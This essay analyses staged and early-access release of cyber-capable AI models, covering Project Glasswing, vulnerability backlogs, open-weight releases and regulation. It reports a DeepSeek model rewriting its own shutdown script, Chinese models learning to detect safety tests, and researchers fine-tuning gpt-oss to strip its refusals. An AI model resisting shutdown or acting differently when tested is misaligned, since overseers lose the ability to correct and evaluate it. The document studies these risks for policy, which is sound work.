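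*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for early access to work. Attackers must not already know about a flaw, the software's maker must patch it before anyone else finds it, and most users must install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes all three less likely. Even before that, the benefits of finding and disclosing flaws were uncertain. In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that doing so made software much better.

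AI developers began releasing models in stages for similar reasons. In 2019 OpenAI published its text-generating model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it feared that people would use the larger versions to produce misleading text. In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which providers host their models instead of releasing the weights. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted and downloadable models in between. None of these approaches included a way to calculate how long a stage should last.

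### A race with a head start

Landolt and colleagues try to calculate the effect of early access with a game between a provider, a defender and an attacker. The provider moves first and chooses a window *W*, the number of rounds during which only the defender has the new model. Each round represents a week, and the game lasts 48 rounds. If *W* is zero, the defender and attacker get the model at the same time. The provider can also withhold it from both for the whole game.

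The defender and the attacker then race over one, two or three flaws:

- The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it.
- The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can instead compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

The attacker and the defender each attempt one step on one flaw per round. Their chances of success depend on which AI model they have, except that shipping a tested patch always works. Each week a shipped patch reaches another 11% of the affected computers, so full coverage takes about nine weeks. An attack causes one unit of damage multiplied by the share of computers still unpatched.

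The attacker tries to do as much damage as possible and the defender tries to prevent it. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last round, which gives the expected damage for every possible window. The provider's payoff is

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *c* × *ℓ*(*W*)

Here *u* is the defender's welfare, a negative number that combines the expected damage with a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The provider withholds the model from the attacker for *ℓ* weeks and loses *c* for each week of delay. It chooses the *ℓ* with the highest payoff.

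The main result is that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' models, and hardly at all on how good the models are. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the older Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47. Withholding the new model from both sides creates no gap, so it delays the provider by 48 weeks without giving the defender a head start.

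### What the weekly rates imply

If an attempt succeeds with probability *κ* each week, the average wait for a success is 1/*κ* weeks. With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. For a single flaw, the averages are:

- Attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks
- Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

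An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 finds flaws at a rate of 0.22 per week and writes exploits at 0.14 per week, so needs about 11.7 weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14) to do both. The same calculation applies to the other models that Landolt and colleagues rated.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch | Ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | Defender, by 4.6 |
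| OpenAI o4-mini | OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | Defender, by 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | Attacker, by 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 |

Better models speed up both attackers and defenders, but defenders have more steps to complete, and the newest models improved most at writing exploits. Early access moves the defender from three weeks behind the attacker to a week and a half ahead. But a patch takes nine weeks to reach everyone, so an attacker who finishes after 11.7 weeks would find only about 17% of computers patched.

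The full game also includes chance, attacks based on patches, and the attacker's access to the new model once the window closes. With two flaws, the provider's best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, this window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, the same as when both sides had GPT-4o. Landolt and colleagues assume the provider loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 units over the whole window.

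With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks, slightly longer than the roughly 10 weeks the defender needs on average to ship the patch. With two flaws, the best window is also slightly longer than the average patching time, which is about 20 weeks. This makes the result hard to apply to a company with hundreds of flaws, which has many engineers working in parallel but also a much longer queue.

### How reliable are the 24 weeks?

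Landolt and colleagues warn that their game identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration, partly because nobody has measured the weekly rates. Instead, the language model GPT-5.1 estimated them after reading benchmark results and system cards, playing the roles of five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. To test how much errors in these estimates would matter, the researchers drew 150 random sets of rates for each change of model. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the model change, reaching 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

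This check is weaker than it looks, because the size of the random variation came from the disagreement among the five roles. If GPT-5.1 is wrong about how a benchmark score translates into a week's progress, all five roles will probably share the error. Both sides may be much faster than the game assumes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a published flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably excludes flaws not yet patched. In the game, writing, testing and shipping a patch takes almost seven weeks.

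The cost of delay is another guess. No public data exist, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and picked one at which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. A provider with a higher cost would choose a shorter window, which might be too short for society because the provider bears the cost of waiting while most of the benefit goes to other people.

The most important assumption is that attackers have nothing better than Opus 4.6 during the early-access window. By early June 2026, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.8 to the public, and OpenAI was close behind. Meserole told a US congressional subcommittee that a version of GPT-5.5 had solved one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks by the end of April (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include both companies. He argued that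 such abilities followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody.

The defender's lead disappears if attackers have even a somewhat better model. If the attackers' two rates rose a quarter of the way from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, to about 0.24 and 0.17, they would need 10.0 weeks on average, slightly less than the defender. Early access would still be better than giving attackers Mythos Preview itself, but the defender would no longer usually finish first. A 24-week window starting on 7 April would have run until 22 September, 19 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, further waiting costs the provider money without helping anyone.

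In the game, the defender can also see the attacker's progress on each flaw. Real defenders often learn of an exploit only when someone uses it, so they can't tell which flaw to patch first. Landolt and colleagues argue that this simplification doesn't change which policy is best, because the protection comes from the gap between the models. Their argument is reasonable for the choice of policy, but early access may help less when defenders use their head start to patch the wrong flaws.

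In the game, users take an average of 63 days to install a patch. That figure comes from real data for the software industry, but the time varies widely between products. Firefox normally updates itself, while a hospital may run an old scanner for years without updating it. If patches reached everyone within about 16 days, attackers in the game would gain nothing from studying them. Automatic updates, which the 2023 guidelines recommend, would therefore make an early-access window of any length more useful.

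### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced both Mythos Preview and the programme for defenders on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

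The flaws Mythos Preview found early on help explain why Anthropic withheld it from the public. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let attackers crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The software's developers had patched both flaws before the announcement.

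The early result that drew the most attention came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 fixes from earlier work with Opus 4.6. However, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three of the more than 40 flaws it listed, so many of the 271 were probably minor. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them. Still, Mozilla found the flaws, fixed them and sent the fixes to its users within weeks, which is how early access is supposed to work.

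In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said the company had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. The company released Fable 5 to the public a week later.

The two launches were 63 days apart, or nine rounds of the game. At the game's rollout speed, a patch shipped on 7 April would only just have reached every computer by the second launch. Some partners had a few more weeks because they had started before the announcement.

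Fable 5 passed risky cyber requests to a weaker model, so the 63 days don't quite fit the game's definition of a window. If that safeguard held, defenders with access to Mythos kept their lead after the general release. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards for future work, so the game doesn't cover this policy or how much early access adds to it.

Anthropic had always made general release depend on its safeguards, not on how many flaws defenders had fixed. That makes sense for a hosted model, but it means nobody had to check whether early access had given defenders enough time.

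### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Six weeks into the programme, patching had become the bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs networks for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't see how many of their flaws the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it.

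The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the public figures as of May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
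| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some of it is harmless, since many reports were recent, some were wrong, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. But an attacker with a similar model might find any of the real flaws in the backlog.

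In May several maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Meanwhile, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Anthropic's scanning product, which ran on Opus 4.7, a public and less capable model. These customers were fixing their own code and may have counted many small flaws, but the contrast still suggests that defenders needed people to make repairs more than they needed a better model. The game also supports this, because the speed of writing and testing patches affected the damage more than any other rate did.

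VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes and just 15 new ones since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every flaw that a maintainer has released a fix for, whether or not anyone replied to the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repaired software.

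VulnCheck has a stronger case on report quality. By its count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor, with nine still undecided. Those reports came from a scanning service that sends findings, often without human review, to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms checked. It also includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

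In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

Anthropic can't publish unpatched flaws, but it does publish hashes of many findings. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone check later that it hasn't changed. Readers will be able to use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic's descriptions are the ones it recorded at the time, but not that the flaws are serious or that another model would have missed them.

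### Have attacks become less common?

VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and evidence that attackers had exploited two of the flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number of exploited flaws could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had plenty of easier targets. The count also leaves out the thousands of flaws that have no public entry yet.

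Overall trends have the same problem. Brinqa, another security vendor, describes April to September as a period of record vulnerability discovery and flat exploitation. A supporter of early access would expect that pattern, but so would someone who thinks Mythos Preview made little difference, and nobody can observe the same months without Project Glasswing to tell which of them is right.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar software inside and outside the programme. If early access works, attackers should exploit fewer new flaws in the partners' products than in comparable products whose makers had to wait. Anthropic chose partners with especially important software, which attackers probably target more, so a fair comparison would have to account for each group's trend before April. Partners would also have to publish when they found and fixed each flaw.

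### Do large firms benefit most?

Most of the launch partners are among the world's largest technology companies. Early access serves the public, but it also gives a commercial advantage to the several partners that sell security products, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They could use Mythos Preview two months before smaller competitors could buy even the public version.

The best reply is that early access also protects organisations that don't have it. A small dental practice doesn't write its own operating system, so it gains more from Microsoft scanning Windows than from scanning anything itself. Anthropic chose partners partly for their reach, and it estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations added in June could affect more than 100 million people. If a provider can safely admit only 50 organisations, it should start with those whose repairs protect the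 most people.

Early access for defenders reduces harm only for people who install the resulting fixes. Meserole told Congress that small and under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are particularly exposed. These operators often have old equipment and few staff. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because breaking in was not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort required.

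Early access could make some users who update slowly less safe. Every patch helps attackers find the flaw it repairs, and in the two-flaw game the attacker relied on patches for up to 54% of exploits when users updated slowly. A clinic that takes a year to update could therefore be attacked through a flaw that nobody would have found without the programme.

There is also the software that no partner maintains. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access then, at most about one in a thousand of those it expected to need them. Anthropic has since let security teams and independent researchers apply for access, and has moved the original members into the highest tier of that scheme.

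A simultaneous public release would still not have been fairer. Without safeguards, it would have given criminals the same tool on the same day, and small operators would have been least able to respond. Helping small operators install patches would do more for them than giving them the model.

### Does it only postpone the harm?

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A sceptic could conclude that early access only postpones the attacks until the following year.

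Whether early access reduces harm depends on what defenders do before attackers catch up. Suppose (the figures are invented) that defenders patch 60% of the flaws attackers could find, and that 70% of users install each patch in time. The programme then permanently closes 42% of the openings and only delays attacks through the other 58%. If defenders patch 12%, the share of reported open-source flaws known to be fixed by November, and the installation rate stays the same, it closes about 8%.

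Developers keep adding flaws as they write new code, so a single round of repairs loses value over time. But partners have also started using Mythos Preview to check software before they ship it. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that never reaches users, so this benefit continues even after they get an equal model, and it might matter more than the head start.

Postponing harm has some value even if defenders fix little, because providers can use the time to build safeguards, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. But early access can also make partners fix flaws more slowly if they believe nobody else can find them, and each partner gives attackers another place to steal access or a list of unpatched flaws.

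### Shorter deadlines

In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure deadline for ordinary software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to reports made from January 2027. Makers of software that is slow to fix, such as systems for critical infrastructure, can agree a longer timetable. The old deadline assumed that people would write the patches and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic says neither assumption still holds, and that different people are increasingly finding the same flaws.

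VulnCheck's figures fit this. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, although such a sudden jump may partly reflect a change in record-keeping. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, criminals can probably find them too.

This also suggests that long early-access windows may be risky. The game's 24-week window depends on attackers making slow progress with an older model, while Anthropic now doubts that a serious flaw will stay private for even 13 weeks. Shorter deadlines will not give overworked maintainers more time or staff, but Anthropic says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can.

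The comparison with disclosure also fails because early access may have no deadline. A software maker knows the day the details of a flaw will become public, and in Arora's analysis this makes it hurry. Project Glasswing's partners had no such date. In April, Anthropic said that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally and hoped to offer similar models once it had the safeguards. To create the same pressure, a provider could announce at the start when early access will end and publish how many serious flaws each partner still has to fix.

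## What changes when the weights are published?

An early-access window ends as soon as another developer publishes an equally capable model. In November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models in three new simulated networks and found that they did about equally well. Anthropic checks people before it lets them use Mythos, but anyone can download Kimi. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the institute's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

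Testing before release matters more when the weights are published, because nobody can recall them. If someone finds a problem later, the provider can only publish a corrected version, and attackers will keep the old one.

A provider that publishes weights also needs to assess the most harmful model that someone could make from them, because people who download the weights don't get the provider's filters and can train away the refusals. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

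The duty to set secure defaults shrinks, because whoever runs the model chooses the instructions, filters and tools.

### Retraining a model to do harm

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that determined attackers will change the model first. Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, they tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could:

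1. They imagined a skilled attacker with good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.
2. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
3. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions. It lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model plant errors for it to find.
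4. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 exercises from security competitions, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.
5. They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below "High" risk, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

One biology test shows why refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do once it is retrained. The test consists of long written questions about creating a biological threat, and experts score roughly 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts.

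On OpenAI's other biology tests, the retrained model was less impressive. It remained worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures, and it beat o3 on only one test, by one point. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as high without harmful retraining.

Training the model to hack barely improved its hacking ability. Its small gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too early. Newer models have largely overcome these general weaknesses, so the result is a poor guide to what retraining could do now.

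OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area, and the company published the weights.

### What the reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

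Some of their criticisms affected the results. OpenAI had used an old version of a virology test and too little training data on correcting laboratory procedures. It had not clearly separated refusals from real failures, or explained what a poorly funded attacker could afford. OpenAI corrected all of these problems. It declined to rerun every test by making several attempts and choosing the best answer, because it expected little gain. Its hacking experiments support that expectation, since none of the additional methods it tried improved the score by more than four percentage points.

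Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the rival models, so gpt-oss probably added less to what was already available than their comparison suggests. But they also acknowledge that their training data was small and contained no real zero-days, so a well-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

The test measured what OpenAI could do with 2025 training methods, but the weights will still be available when methods are better and computing is cheaper. A provider should therefore leave a wide margin between the retrained model's score and the level it considers dangerous.

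### Can a safeguard resist removal?

Retraining easily removes a model's refusals, but adding knowledge the model never had is harder. Developers can therefore try to remove dangerous material from the training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount.

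Half of the texts may have been enough to learn from, so this was a weak test of filtering. Kyle O'Brien and co-authors concluded more optimistically in another 2025 paper that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open models. But an attacker can still supply the missing texts through further training or a web search. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers to find flaws.

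In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and will offer them separately to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. In the company's tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known break and had linked several flaws to attack MiniMax's own systems.

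This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic keeps the weights of both. If a developer publishes a model's weights and relies only on trained refusals to restrict it, the restriction lasts until someone retrains the model.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June 2026, and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

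GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit development tasks that had no malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so these results understate how easily someone who removed them could misuse it. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, prompt injection or safeguards.

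The British and American governments finished a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the weights came out. Moonshot launched the hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the two governments' institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the model's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

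Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given the model a way in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that nobody was defending it. Such a network is easier to attack than a well-run company's, but many small organisations also have weak security and nobody watching for attacks.

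Open models improved quickly over the following months. In October, the security company Irregular reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download a month later.

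In July AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, which fits that estimate. If the gap stays the same, defenders have about half a year after a dangerous hosted model launches before criminals can download something similar.

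### What Chinese developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models have a stronger reason to publish test results than developers of hosted ones, because other people have to decide which safeguards to add. Most Chinese developers have published very little. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found:

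| Disclosure | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result that it could match to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies may have run tests without publishing them. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* explains that China requires developers to pass content security assessments before they launch a model to the public. Companies also take part in a safety benchmark run by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, according to the newsletter ChinAI. The count also probably exaggerates the problem for the most capable models, because it treats a minor model from 2021 the same as a flagship from 2026. But Z.ai's silence about GLM-5.2 shows that the problem extends to the most capable models too.

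### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for launching a hosted model and for publishing its weights. The policy covers four risks: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading hosted models.

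| Level | Ability in a risk area | Requirements for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading hosted models | Measures to reduce the risk, analysis of the company's "red lines", and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading hosted models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

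Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters of its hosted service. That would have revealed the 40% in Concordia's test. But this test is milder than OpenAI's, because the model's trained refusals remain. A dangerous model could pass by refusing to answer the testers' questions, unless DeepSeek also retrains it.

The ethics committee has at least seven members. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that they come from DeepSeek's own departments, including product and operations, and the company can invite outside experts. DeepSeek does keep its safety testers separate from the teams that manage releases. It will also state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model. But ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek has not promised to publish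 its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models.

### A chain of small steps

DeepSeek's levels are a version of the marginal-risk test, which measures how much a release adds to existing risk. OpenAI applied the same test to gpt-oss.

Each release changes the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a serious danger. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase from each release.

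Kimi K3.1 Pro has already moved the baseline under DeepSeek's policy. A DeepSeek model slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking now counts as L1 in that area, so its hacking ability doesn't require committee approval. Before November, the same model might have been L2. The L3 boundary also rises whenever a hosted model improves, even if that model's safeguards keep criminals from using its abilities.

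A fixed limit would prevent developers from justifying each release by how little it adds to the risk from earlier ones. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as such a limit if the company applied them at every level and stated them precisely enough for outsiders to check. A developer near the limit would then have to stop even if its model added almost no risk. That seems unfair, since earlier releases created most of the risk, but without a limit no developer has a reason to stop.

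The test also tends to leave out timing. If a rival would have published a similar model five months later, releasing one now gives attackers five extra months. That could matter a lot to defenders who are still installing patches.

### The case for publishing

Published weights can't be recalled, which makes publication dangerous but also protects users. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's customers lost access. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it, whatever happens to the developer. Nobody else can raise the price, change the hospital's copy or decide that the hospital no longer qualifies for access.

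Privacy is another strong reason to publish weights. Anthropic keeps most customers' conversations with its top models for 30 days, while people who host a model themselves need not send patient records or details of unpatched flaws to anyone else. OpenAI expects open models to be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. Its gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on one health benchmark.

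Publishing the weights also lets outsiders examine a model without needing the developer's permission, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Researchers can look inside an open model, alter it and repeat one another's experiments. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's chain of thought to look acceptable, partly so that outsiders could study how to monitor it.

Publishing the weights directly helps defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder. For a security team that Anthropic or OpenAI has turned down, or that works in a country where they don't offer access, open weights may be the only way to use a capable model without heavy restrictions. If only a few companies control the best models, they also decide who can use those models for defense.

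The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. It regards their spread as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how these models behave. A developer could plant hidden behaviour in a model or stop publishing new versions, but it could not take back existing copies. Users of open weights therefore still depend less on the developer than customers of a hosted service do.

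These are good reasons to publish most models. The case for publishing is weakest for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because attackers can use it immediately while many defenders need months to prepare. Delaying the release of that model's weights would preserve most of the benefits, since hospitals and researchers can usually manage with a slightly older model, whereas never releasing them would lose those benefits. Moonshot usually launches a hosted version first, which could provide the delay, but the 11 days it planned before releasing Kimi K3's weights left time for little more than a preliminary test.

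### Secure defaults that remain possible

A criminal who downloads a model can delete any safeguard that protects other people. Safeguards that protect the user are more likely to stay in place, because users have no reason to remove them. One of these is resistance to prompt injection, which the developer can train into the weights. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried took control of GLM-5.2. However, when users tried to override the operator's instructions in one test, gpt-oss kept to them 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's hosted o4-mini.

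Developers can also make the download safer. Some older file formats for weights can contain code that runs when somebody loads the model. The safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them, so loading the file cannot run hidden code. A digital signature lets the user's software check that the file came from the developer and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the original model is safe, and it can't stop people from altering their own copies.

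A developer could also publish a filtering classifier with the weights, along with software that runs both unless the operator turns the classifier off. This would not stop criminals, but it would help small companies that want a safe product but lack the staff to build their own filter. OpenAI warns operators not to show users gpt-oss's raw chain of thought, which may contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, so the software should hide it by default.

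The program that serves the model also needs secure default settings. It should refuse outside connections until the operator sets a password, and keep web browsing and code execution off until the operator enables them. The model's developer often doesn't write this program but can supply a configuration file with these settings, so that they apply unless the operator changes them.

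## What do governments require, and can they stop a release?

China requires developers to pass a content security assessment before launching a model to the public. The main laws in Europe and the United States require tests, documents or secure settings rather than prior permission, and authorities can punish providers that do not comply. Even so, the US government interrupted two releases in June 2026, using export controls against Claude Fable 5 and asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners.

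### What the rules demand

Several requests in the 2023 guidelines have since become law or formal standards. The table compares two EU laws, a British code and the standard that the European body ETSI based on it, and two American state laws.

| Rule | Binding? | Before release | Applies from | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Yes | Evaluate and red-team the model, reduce severe risks, protect it from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
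| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Deliver products secure by default and without known exploitable flaws | December 2027, but reporting duties since September 2026 | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI cyber security code and ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Test every model and system as part of a security assessment | January 2025 (the code) | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
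| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Much the same as in California | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

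A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details for providers that sign it. They give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the day it goes on the market. The report must contain the provider's reasons for going ahead:

- why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and what safety margin it has left
- which foreseeable conditions would make that argument fail
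- how it reached the decision, and whether outsiders contributed

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Providers that don't sign, such as Meta in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

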